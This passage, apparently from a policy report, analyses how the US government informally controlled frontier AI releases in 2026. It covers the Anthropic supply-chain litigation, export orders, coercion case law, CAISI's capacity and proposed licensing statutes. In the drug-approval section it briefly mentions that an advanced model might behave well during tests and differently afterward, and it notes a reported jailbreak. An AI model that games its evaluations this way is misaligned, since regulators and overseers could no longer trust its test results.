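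The dispute began because Anthropic did not allow the department to use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, while the department wanted the right to "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told Anthropic on February 24 that it had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply the models without restrictions.

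After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Taken literally, this barred an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude even for its payroll. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the FDA. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This is a litigant's estimate of its own losses, but the customers' reaction makes a large figure believable.

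Hegseth had invoked two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It sued in both on March 9, and the courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures after 17 days and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures had been imposed. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic had a back door into the models the military was running, but still argued that it could not "trust" the company. Lin concluded that this distrust came from Anthropic's public criticism and that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company. She held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before they took effect.

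In the other case, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The judges disagreed mainly about how the statute defines a supply chain risk. It uses terms such as "sabotage" and "manipulate", which Anthropic argued imply hostile intent. The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, close to "control", so that a company's motives do not matter. Judge Karen Henderson objected that any contractor willing to enforce its own contract would then become a risk as soon as the department found the terms unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic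 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns other contractors of the same consequence.

The department's position has some merit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces real uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product, even if the supplier means well. This would be a good reason for the department to stop buying Claude, but it is a much weaker reason to tell an aircraft manufacturer what to use for payroll.

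Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and defense work, but Lin ruled against the broader boycott.

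Although neither lawsuit concerned the release of a model, other developers could learn from them that the administration would use an unusual power against an American company, and that even a company with good arguments might spend seven months in court and then lose.

### Early access and blame

Officials can also influence a company by offering it benefits. A developer that joins the review can find out whether its model is covered and get its early customers cleared. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* concludes that "the incentives do the coercing". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, adds that giving the government early access can protect a company's market position and help it win federal contracts.

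The offer would be worth much less without a threat behind it. Before 2026, a company could give 50 banks early access to a model without clearance. Clearance became valuable after officials showed, with Mythos Preview in April and more forcefully in June, that they might object to a company's choice of customers.

Fear of blame could lead a company to comply even if it had nothing to fear from officials. Suppose a developer skips the government's review and criminals then use its model to shut down a hospital. In a negligence case, a court would ask whether the developer took the care a reasonable company would have taken, and the victims' lawyers would point out that every competitor had let the government look first. The law firm Ropes & Gray observes that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". No court has yet applied that reasoning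 to an AI developer, so this is a forecast, but it suggests that the pressure to comply will grow with each company that joins and could outlast the present administration.

Complying with requests doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid a formal order. Anthropic says it tested Fable 5 with government officials before release and received assurances that the model was safe (Londoño 2026, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*). The export order still came three days after the launch.

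### The company's calculation

If these pressures are measured in money, a company will comply with a request to delay when

D < p × L

Here D is the cost of the delay, p is the probability that officials will retaliate if the company refuses, and L is what the company would lose if they retaliated. The expected loss from refusing is p × L.

In an illustrative case, officials ask a company to wait two weeks. The delay would cost $200 million in sales. Retaliation for refusing would cost $3 billion through a suspended model, canceled contracts and lost customers. The company should wait if the chance of retaliation is above about 6.7% ($200 million divided by $3 billion) and otherwise refuse.

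Now suppose nobody has yet seen this administration punish a developer. The company thinks there is a 5% chance that the administration is tough, meaning that it would retaliate against half of all refusals, and a 95% chance that it is lenient and would retaliate against only 1%. The probability of retaliation is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 3.5%. The expected loss is about $104 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the company refuses.

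Officials then punish a competitor, which a tough administration is 50 times as likely to do as a lenient one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the administration is tough rises from 5% to about 72%. The probability of retaliation against the next refusal rises to about 37%, and the expected loss from refusing rises to $1.1 billion. The company should now comply, even though nothing about it, its model or the law has changed. Every other developer that watched the episode can make the same calculation, so a single punishment can lead many companies to comply.

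The actual June order was harder to interpret, because Anthropic already had a bitter quarrel with the administration. Just Security mentions speculation that officials had singled the company out. A competitor on good terms with the White House might have thought there was an 80% chance that the order was purely about that quarrel and so was no evidence of its own risk. In the example, its estimate of the probability of retaliation would still be about 10%, above the break-even point.

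Some evidence suggests that the order followed a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If that is right, other developers saw a company turn down an informal request and then receive a formal order. Londoño goes further and predicts that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will "likely face retaliatory action". That prediction rests on very few cases. Anthropic had reportedly refused to delay the release, but it had not refused testing.

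Anthropic's cooperation before the launch also means the inequality needs a correction. Complying lowers the risk of punishment but does not remove it, so p should be the risk after refusing minus the risk after complying. If officials punish cooperative companies nearly as often as defiant ones, p shrinks and companies have less reason to cooperate, so a government that wants its requests obeyed has to be reasonably predictable.

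The inequality also limits what officials can ask for. At $100 million a week, refusing would become cheaper than waiting for the company in the example after about 11 weeks. A request to wait six months would probably end in a refusal or a lawsuit, and the government would then need a real legal power.

Companies could lower the risk by refusing together, since officials would hesitate to shut down every leading American model at once. But each company gains customers while a competitor waits. RUSI notes that without a common standard, each lab negotiates with the government alone, and that a company already carrying the supply chain label has little leverage to refuse.

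### Regulation by threat

Legal scholars described this kind of pressure long before frontier models existed. In *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997), Lars Noah used "arm-twisting" for cases where an agency threatens a penalty or withholds a benefit to obtain something it could not order directly. The June request to OpenAI fits that description if OpenAI believed a penalty was possible. In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu treated warning letters, press releases and private meetings as a distinct way to regulate, alongside making rules and deciding cases, and defended it for rapidly changing industries.

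The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modeled this kind of compliance in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a regulator offers a polluter a voluntary agreement to reduce its emissions. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a mandatory standard, so the company accepts only if the agreement costs it no more than the expected cost of the law. For instance, if a law would cost the company $500 million and has a 40% chance of passing, the company will accept an agreement that costs it up to $200 million. This condition is the inequality above with the cost of the law in place of L.

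Segerson and Miceli found that a regulator and a company can generally reach an agreement, because a flexible arrangement is cheaper than a rigid law and they can share the savings. How much pollution the agreement prevents depends on how likely the law is and on who has more bargaining power. If the law is unlikely and the company bargains well, the public gets much less protection than a good law would provide, even though everyone can announce a success. So even if every AI developer participated, that would not show that the reviews are strict.

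AI companies face a legislative threat of this kind. Reddy cites an assessment by the Council on Foreign Relations that the labs will probably take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". But a law applies to a whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the cooperating to others, since it benefits anyway if their cooperation dissuades Congress from legislating. An export letter goes to one company, which bears the whole loss if it holds out. Executive threats are therefore better at securing obedience, but companies know less about them in advance. They can read a bill and prepare for it, whereas Anthropic learned what its punishment was when the letter arrived.

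### The Supreme Court on coercion without orders

The Constitution puts some limits on what officials can achieve by threats. The main cases are about speech.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission could not ban books, but its notices thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the publishers sued. The state argued that the distributor had acted voluntarily. The Supreme Court disagreed because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". It held that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

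*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to financial pressure. The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it cut ties with gun groups. The court held unanimously that officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others, but may not use the power of the state to coerce a third party into punishing speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

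In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs could not sue because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause the removal of their posts in the future. It therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

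The request to OpenAI would look fairly coercive under *Vullo*, even if nobody mentioned consequences, because the government had power over the company and had just used it on a competitor. But that matters only if the request restricted speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. Some federal courts held in the 1990s and 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, in cases about exporting encryption software. A model's parameters are numbers that no one can read as an argument, although its answers are words. Even a court that considered a release to be speech might allow a short delay over the model's hacking abilities, since that concern is unrelated to the opinions in its answers.

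The cases would help a developer far more if officials delayed a model because of its political answers, or punished a company for criticizing them. Lin relied on *Vullo* in the Anthropic case for this reason, and rejected the government's argument that a contract dispute could not involve speech. A company challenging an ordinary delay on security grounds would have to rely on administrative law, which usually requires a final agency decision. An informal White House request probably isn't one.

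*Murthy* creates a further obstacle for outsiders. A bank that was left off a list of early partners would have to show that officials kept it off, and the company could reply that it had chosen the partners itself. The government could support that reply by citing OpenAI's public description of its limited preview as the best path to a wider release.

### Why companies rarely sue

In all three Supreme Court cases, the companies that officials had pressured did not sue. The distributor, the insurers and the platforms each had a continuing relationship with the government, and others harmed by their compliance sued instead. Legion's case against the export order followed the same pattern.

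Lawsuits are also slow compared with the delays they would challenge. The limits on GPT-5.6 and the export controls each ended within three weeks. Lin's first order took 17 days, which is very fast for a federal court, and the D.C. Circuit needed more than six months even on an expedited schedule. Even a company that eventually wins may get no damages. After the Supreme Court ruled for the NRA, a lower court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

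HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating may bring "faster and more favorable outcomes than litigation". Anthropic's record partly supports this. The company sued over the designation after its relationship with the Pentagon had collapsed. The designation had no end date and threatened billions in revenue. Anthropic negotiated over the export order, which had stopped all sales of its best models and could be lifted by officials with a letter.

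## The case for relying on informal licensing

Hardly anyone openly defends an unwritten government veto over AI models, and the White House denies having one. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because such "overreach" would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). In July it said it had neither approved nor disapproved the wide release of GPT-5.6, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports. By this account, the companies and the government work together voluntarily. Sam Altman, whose company had just waited two weeks for its full launch, called the process "very productive".

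Evidence of cleared customer lists makes the denial hard to accept. But the arrangement may be useful even if officials describe it badly, and others have defended parts of it on their merits.

### A permanent arrangement or a stopgap

Supporters disagree about how long informal licensing should last. The White House has announced no plan to replace it with a licensing law. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also endorsed "voluntary partnerships", with the NSA leading the evaluations. The lobbying firm BGR Group told clients that a voluntary framework was "a workable starting point", without saying what it should lead to. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, noted that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory.

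Others accept informal licensing only until Congress acts. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported the order's aims but wanted to make reporting and monitoring compulsory. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, told Axios that the administration's efforts were "the right thing for the companies and for the government" in the circumstances, which he blamed on years of inaction.

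People who want informal review as a stopgap need to show only that it is better than no review for a year or two. Those who want it permanently must also show that it would be better than a well-drafted law, which is much harder.

### The "kick the tires" proposal

Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier published the most detailed plan for voluntary testing, *Kicking the Tires* (2026), on May 5, four weeks before the order. They first looked for a law that would let the president compel companies to submit models, and found none that clearly did. The best candidate was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president give defense contracts priority, subsidize critical goods and collect information about industry. Forcing a company to hand over a model does not clearly fall under any of these powers.

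They proposed a voluntary sequence instead:

1. A developer gives CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, any model with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before general release.
2. CAISI tests it, using evaluations that the public can inspect.
3. If the model would put critical systems at risk, CAISI warns CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks.
4. CISA's director decides whether a significant incident is likely to occur imminently, which is the legal condition for using an emergency cyber fund.
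5. The fund pays to find weaknesses and protect networks, including those of local governments and private companies.

Developers learn what a model can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against it, and the plan addresses this real problem. Ball and Frazier imagined a company releasing a strong hacking model days before the November elections. Even if nobody used it to attack a voting system, losing candidates could claim that somebody had. A short testing period would make that claim less believable and protect the developer from blame.

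No official in this sequence decides whether the company may release its model, so the proposal isn't informal licensing and offers little support for the customer approvals that followed. Ball and Frazier also expected voluntary testing to be the framework "most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table". By late June Ball wanted legislation, and his newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* outlined a law for the next 6 to 18 months. He was about to join OpenAI when he wrote it, which he disclosed.

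### Models change faster than rules

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and other scholars write about the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to move faster than the law that governs it. They usually propose "soft law", meaning guidelines, standards and codes of conduct that set expectations but are not legally enforceable. A study for a symposium at Marchant's law school, summarized on the blog Technology Liberation Front, finds that American policymakers increasingly rely on soft law for this reason. AEI's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* suggests that decentralized methods may suit fast-moving technologies better than any single formal tool.

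Rules for AI can go out of date as the technology improves. Suppose a statute covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months. Two years later, a developer could build an equally capable model with an eighth as much computing, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the statute would not cover it. Ball makes the same point about efficiency in general terms, and warned in June that even a safety standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September.

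However, soft law is usually public. A company can read a voluntary standard and decide whether to follow it. Scholars' support for such standards does not imply support for an unpublished procedure in which officials can refuse permission.

Tim Wu's argument comes closer to defending what happened in 2026 because it is explicitly about threats. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) argues that threats are best justified when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. Without them, an agency would have to either make a binding rule, which would probably last a long time despite resting on poor information, or do nothing during what might be a critical period. A threat lets the agency influence companies while it learns. One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission told internet providers to respect four freedoms of their users,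 long before the agency had a rule on the subject.

Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, calls this a false dilemma. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or start writing a rule and abandon it later. If the danger is urgent, the Administrative Procedure Act already allows emergency rules. Brito also doubts that uncertainty can limit agencies' use of threats.

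The last objection is especially serious for AI. Wu thought informal methods were much harder to justify once an industry had settled down, so his argument seems to support using them only temporarily. But if models keep gaining important abilities every few months, the industry may never settle, and officials could use threats indefinitely on the grounds that the facts are still unclear.

Brito's alternative of investigating first also has a weakness, because an investigation can take too long. In October, Trump gave Jay Clayton's task force 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). That is reasonable for writing policy but far too slow for deciding what to do about a model due out next week. An emergency rule would be quicker if some agency had the authority to issue one.

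A related worry is that Congress would legislate too early and write the wrong test into law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues against the common belief that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking. But the paper objects to prescriptive control of new technology, which an official also exercises by blocking a model by email. A statute also doesn't have to contain the technical test. Congress could specify who decides, how quickly, and how decisions can be appealed, let an agency update the test, and make the law expire after three years. So although the pace of AI is a strong reason to keep technical thresholds out of legislation, it does little to justify leaving the procedure unwritten.

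While officials wait for better facts, companies grow richer and better connected. By the time the government knows what rule it wants, the companies may be able to block it.

### Acting within days

Officials moved quickly in June 2026. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety guardrails. The Commerce Department ordered export controls three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. Ordinary rulemaking, with a public draft and a comment period, would have taken months.

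The example is a better argument for speed than for informality. Commerce issued a formal order under a statute, albeit a poorly suited one, after an informal request for a pause had reportedly failed. Congress could give an agency a similar emergency power designed for AI models, with a time limit and a right of appeal.

Acting quickly also had a drawback, because the government and the industry had never agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify intervention. A source familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared severity scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. Officials could have prepared such a scale in advance and still acted within days.

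### Whether the government has the experts

Quick decisions are valuable only if someone competent has examined the model. CAISI is the government's main office for testing AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington and mentions Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models can do, and the May agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST (2026). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* notes that CAISI also leads a task force on national security testing with members from more than ten agencies.

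The center's leadership and budget are much weaker. In April the White House removed its new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). In November the center still had only an acting director, who also runs NIST (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

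The center's regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. A loan raised the total to about $15 million in 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do the work Trump's AI plan assigns it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to write the center into law. The bill would raise its funding to $20 million, less than a quarter of the institute's estimate.

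CAISI's lack of influence may damage the case for informal licensing more than its lack of money does. It seems to have tested Fable 5 in the days before the export order, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. Transformer nevertheless concludes that the evaluations had little effect and that the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, Cabinet members and business leaders. The published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's two models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

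In June, officials also told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was only partial. Khanna (2026), a letter from Democratic congressman Ro Khanna to the Commerce Department, cites a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI carried out with the British institute. The center's page on NIST's website, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses its new name, also lists an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Outsiders can see some of the center's work on foreign models, but much less of its work on the American models whose release officials were deciding.

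Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this will let political staff alter or suppress findings. Others hope it will bring the center more prominence and money, and it might at least allow the testers to be present when officials make decisions.

The NSA, which has the final say on which models are covered, presumably has plenty of hacking expertise. But the Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

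A formal licensing agency would need the same scarce experts as the informal arrangement, so understaffing alone is not a reason to prefer a statute. But a statute can require officials to base a refusal on a technical finding, and a court can overturn a refusal made without one. Officials under the informal arrangement could commission a good evaluation and then ignore it.

### What has to stay secret

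The NSA has information about foreign hackers and unpatched software that it cannot put in a public rule. A published benchmark would show adversaries which weaknesses the United States worries about most. Developers might also train their models to score just below the threshold without making them any safer. These are good reasons to keep the test questions and the threshold classified.

They do not explain why it should be secret who decides, how long the decision takes and how a company can object. As Axios pointed out, the order itself classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Similarly, the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies uses classified intelligence but works under a statute with published deadlines.

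In June, Ball doubted that the administration had a finished standard to protect. He thought it did not know what precautions would satisfy it, and he expected it to keep refusing general releases until it knew. The approval of GPT-5.6 two weeks later showed that he had been too pessimistic. But the approval did not reveal the standard, so companies planning their next model still had only the outcome to go on.

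### Reversing a mistake

An informal request is easy to withdraw. Officials can drop a bad one with a phone call, and a new administration can abandon the whole practice without an act of Congress. A bad statute may last for years because repealing it takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature. By then, some companies will probably have learned to profit from it.

The same flexibility lets officials change their minds in the other direction, as Anthropic found when the export order followed what the company had taken as assurances about Fable 5. Ball compares the situation to the cryptocurrency industry's. He recalls that even most committed libertarians there came to prefer clear rules after the Biden administration's enforcement campaign.

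The value of reversibility depends on how often officials make mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bad test costs the industry c per week. A statute has a 20% chance of containing one, and Congress takes two years to correct it, so the expected cost is 0.2 × 104 × c, or about 21c. Officials who decide case by case get half their decisions wrong but correct each error in three weeks, so the expected cost is 1.5c per decision. Informality is then cheaper for up to 13 decisions over the two years, and the statute is cheaper beyond that. Five developers releasing two models a year each would pass 13 decisions in the second year.

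Reversibility is most valuable at the beginning, when there are few decisions and nobody knows the right test. That is a reason to use informal licensing as a stopgap rather than a permanent arrangement.

### Evidence that would vindicate this view

The most persuasive evidence for informal licensing would be a documented case in which government testers found a serious danger before release, the developer fixed it, and the model reached the public within a few weeks. The closest known case is Fable 5. According to Forlini, the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the model returned. But this work took place after the model's launch and under a formal order.

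Supporters would also need to show that officials treat similar models alike, regardless of which company made them or how friendly it is with the White House. They could do this without publishing the threshold. An inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearance could compare a year of decisions with the classified benchmark and report whether the decisions followed it. If officials had also revised the benchmark several times as models improved, the argument about flexibility would look much stronger.

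For those who want informal licensing only as a stopgap, the best evidence that it worked would be a published standard or a law that draws on what the reviewers learned. If officials are still clearing customers by email under an unpublished framework in 2028, it will have failed as a stopgap. The absence of a major AI-enabled cyberattack in the meantime would prove little, since there might not have been one even without licensing.

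## The case for putting release decisions into law

Some of the sharpest critics of informal licensing agree that the government should sometimes stop a release, but they object to the way officials hold that power. They want Congress to grant it by statute, with a published standard for using it, a time limit on each restriction and a court that can lift the restriction early.

### A necessary power without limits

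The newsletter Transformer took this position just after the June export order against Anthropic's models. It accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, because private companies should not decide alone what risks everyone else bears. But it called the order "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Officials had acted without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold, and only after customers had started using the models. Because the administration was feuding with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether officials were motivated by safety or by a grudge.

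The complaint about timing is the weaker part of this argument. Many jailbreaks are discovered only after release, when large numbers of people start trying to break a model, so any serious regime needs a power of recall like the one drug regulators have. In June, officials lacked an earlier stage at which they had to raise their objections. The complaint about arbitrariness is stronger. With a published threshold and a written finding, a court could have checked whether the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed.

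Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, is more worried about favoritism and secret conditions. A president with an unwritten veto could hold back one company's model and let through a competitor's, perhaps because the president's family had invested in the competitor. Officials could also demand changes to a model's political answers as the price of release. Conner finds this easy to imagine because the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI". Nobody has shown that officials have made such a demand, but a company that gave in to one would have good reason to keep quiet.

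Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These limits would apply "regardless of the authority used", which matters because the June order relied on export rules that a new AI statute might otherwise leave untouched.

A congressional override would be hard to design. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president. An override would therefore have to be an ordinary law, which the president who imposed the restriction could veto. Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to overcome the veto. An expiry date is more practical because the restriction would end unless officials justified it again.

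Anthropic had itself asked for a government veto. Around June 10, two days before the export order, it published a policy framework alongside *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the proposal as one in which the government would test models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, and could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, which knows the tests in advance, Anthropic had none to prepare for.

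### OpenAI's plan for a test without a veto

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in early June, within about a day of the executive order. The company proposed making CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, permanent and better funded. Once CAISI had enough experts, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would test each model's abilities and safeguards within a deadline set by law and recommend improvements.

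Under the blueprint, however, CAISI could not block a release. The developer would make the decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint would therefore require testing but not a license. Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although the company's own plan would not have given the government the power to require this.

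Khan, who analyzed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects most to letting companies release a model when CAISI misses its deadline. Suppose the limit is 30 days, and CAISI can examine only one model at a time, taking 21 days for each. If two companies submit models on the same day, CAISI would finish the second on day 42. But the second company can release its model on day 30, when CAISI is less than halfway through examining it. Models are therefore more likely to be released before CAISI has finished with them when it has many to examine. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, which in this example would delay the second company's release by 12 days.

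The blueprint relies on publicity and legal liability to make companies take CAISI's findings seriously. That may work for most faults, but Khan points out that it fails for the worst ones, since a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack. Still, Khan considers it a legitimate aim to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and the public.

OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan also warns that if Congress cancels the state laws before CAISI is ready, there may be a period when neither set of rules works. Congress can cancel them with one sentence in a bill, but CAISI needs years to build its tests and hire people.

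### What drug approval has that AI lacks

Gary Marcus's comparison with drugs and Anthropic's with aircraft both suggest that a familiar kind of approval could work for AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs partly because companies repeatedly return to the regulator with new products. A drug company earns more from its newest products than from its older ones, partly because of patents, so its profits depend on future approvals. A good reputation with the regulator can make those approvals likelier and faster. AI developers also depend heavily on their newest models and would return for approval within months, so they should have the same incentive to maintain a good reputation.

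Several other conditions are harder to reproduce. A drug regulator can identify the molecule it is approving and the company responsible for it. Scientists know most of what can go wrong, can often estimate the odds, and have established measurements for harms such as liver damage. The regulator knows about a trial because the company must register the drug before testing it on people. Insurers help keep unapproved drugs off the market by refusing to pay for them. The industry is also small enough to supervise.

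AI models are much easier to change after release than drugs are. A customer can train a model further or connect it to software tools, and either change may give it new abilities. It is unclear when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. After a drug's release, a regulator can combine reports from thousands of patients who took the same pill, but reports about differently modified models may not be comparable.

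It is also harder to know what to test. Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight, who described situations where people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. With AI, people may not even be able to list the events. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its flaws, tends to find dangers that someone has already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same weakness, because they did not assume a large enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also learn to behave well during tests and differently afterward.

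Supervision takes a lot of people. Government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no comparable workforce watches AI developers. Even drug regulators struggle to enforce the conditions they set when approving drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008 that found companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies after five years.

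The expense of training a frontier model would make approval regulation easier to enforce by limiting the number of developers. Training also takes so much computing power that regulators could probably detect it. Cheaper training methods would weaken both advantages. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI, but recommend learning from other rules and from better testing methods before adopting it.

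Most of these problems also affect informal licensing. An official who clears a model by email still has to decide whether a modified version needs clearing again, and still depends on the same immature tests. Carpenter and Ezell therefore give good reasons to doubt any kind of approval, but hardly any reason to prefer informal licensing to a system set out in law.

### Three states that require disclosure

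California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, but none requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws as covering transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are documents explaining how a developer will assess and control catastrophic risks. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging around this approach, even though national governments have become less interested in regulation.

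California's SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish its framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If the developer releases a model without safeguards that its framework requires, the state can seek a fine. The state has much less to enforce if the developer committed to very little in its framework. The law does not require state approval before a release.

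The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws count deaths, injuries or damage as catastrophic only if they come from a "single incident". A model that helped a hundred criminals kill one person each might never meet that definition.

Supporters of a federal statute mostly want to add to these laws. Disclosure gives the public and future regulators information that the August framework withholds, but it doesn't let anyone stop a model that is about to cause serious harm.

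### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The first major federal proposal of 2026 would have given a judge the final decision on blocking a model's release. In early June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

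That draft would require the government to persuade a judge before taking a model off the market. In June, Commerce removed two models without doing so, leaving Anthropic to decide whether to contest the removal.

The draft's treatment of state laws caused most of the opposition. It would have overridden many of them for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says these could include all three frontier laws. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged it "net-negative" because of the state laws it would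 displace.

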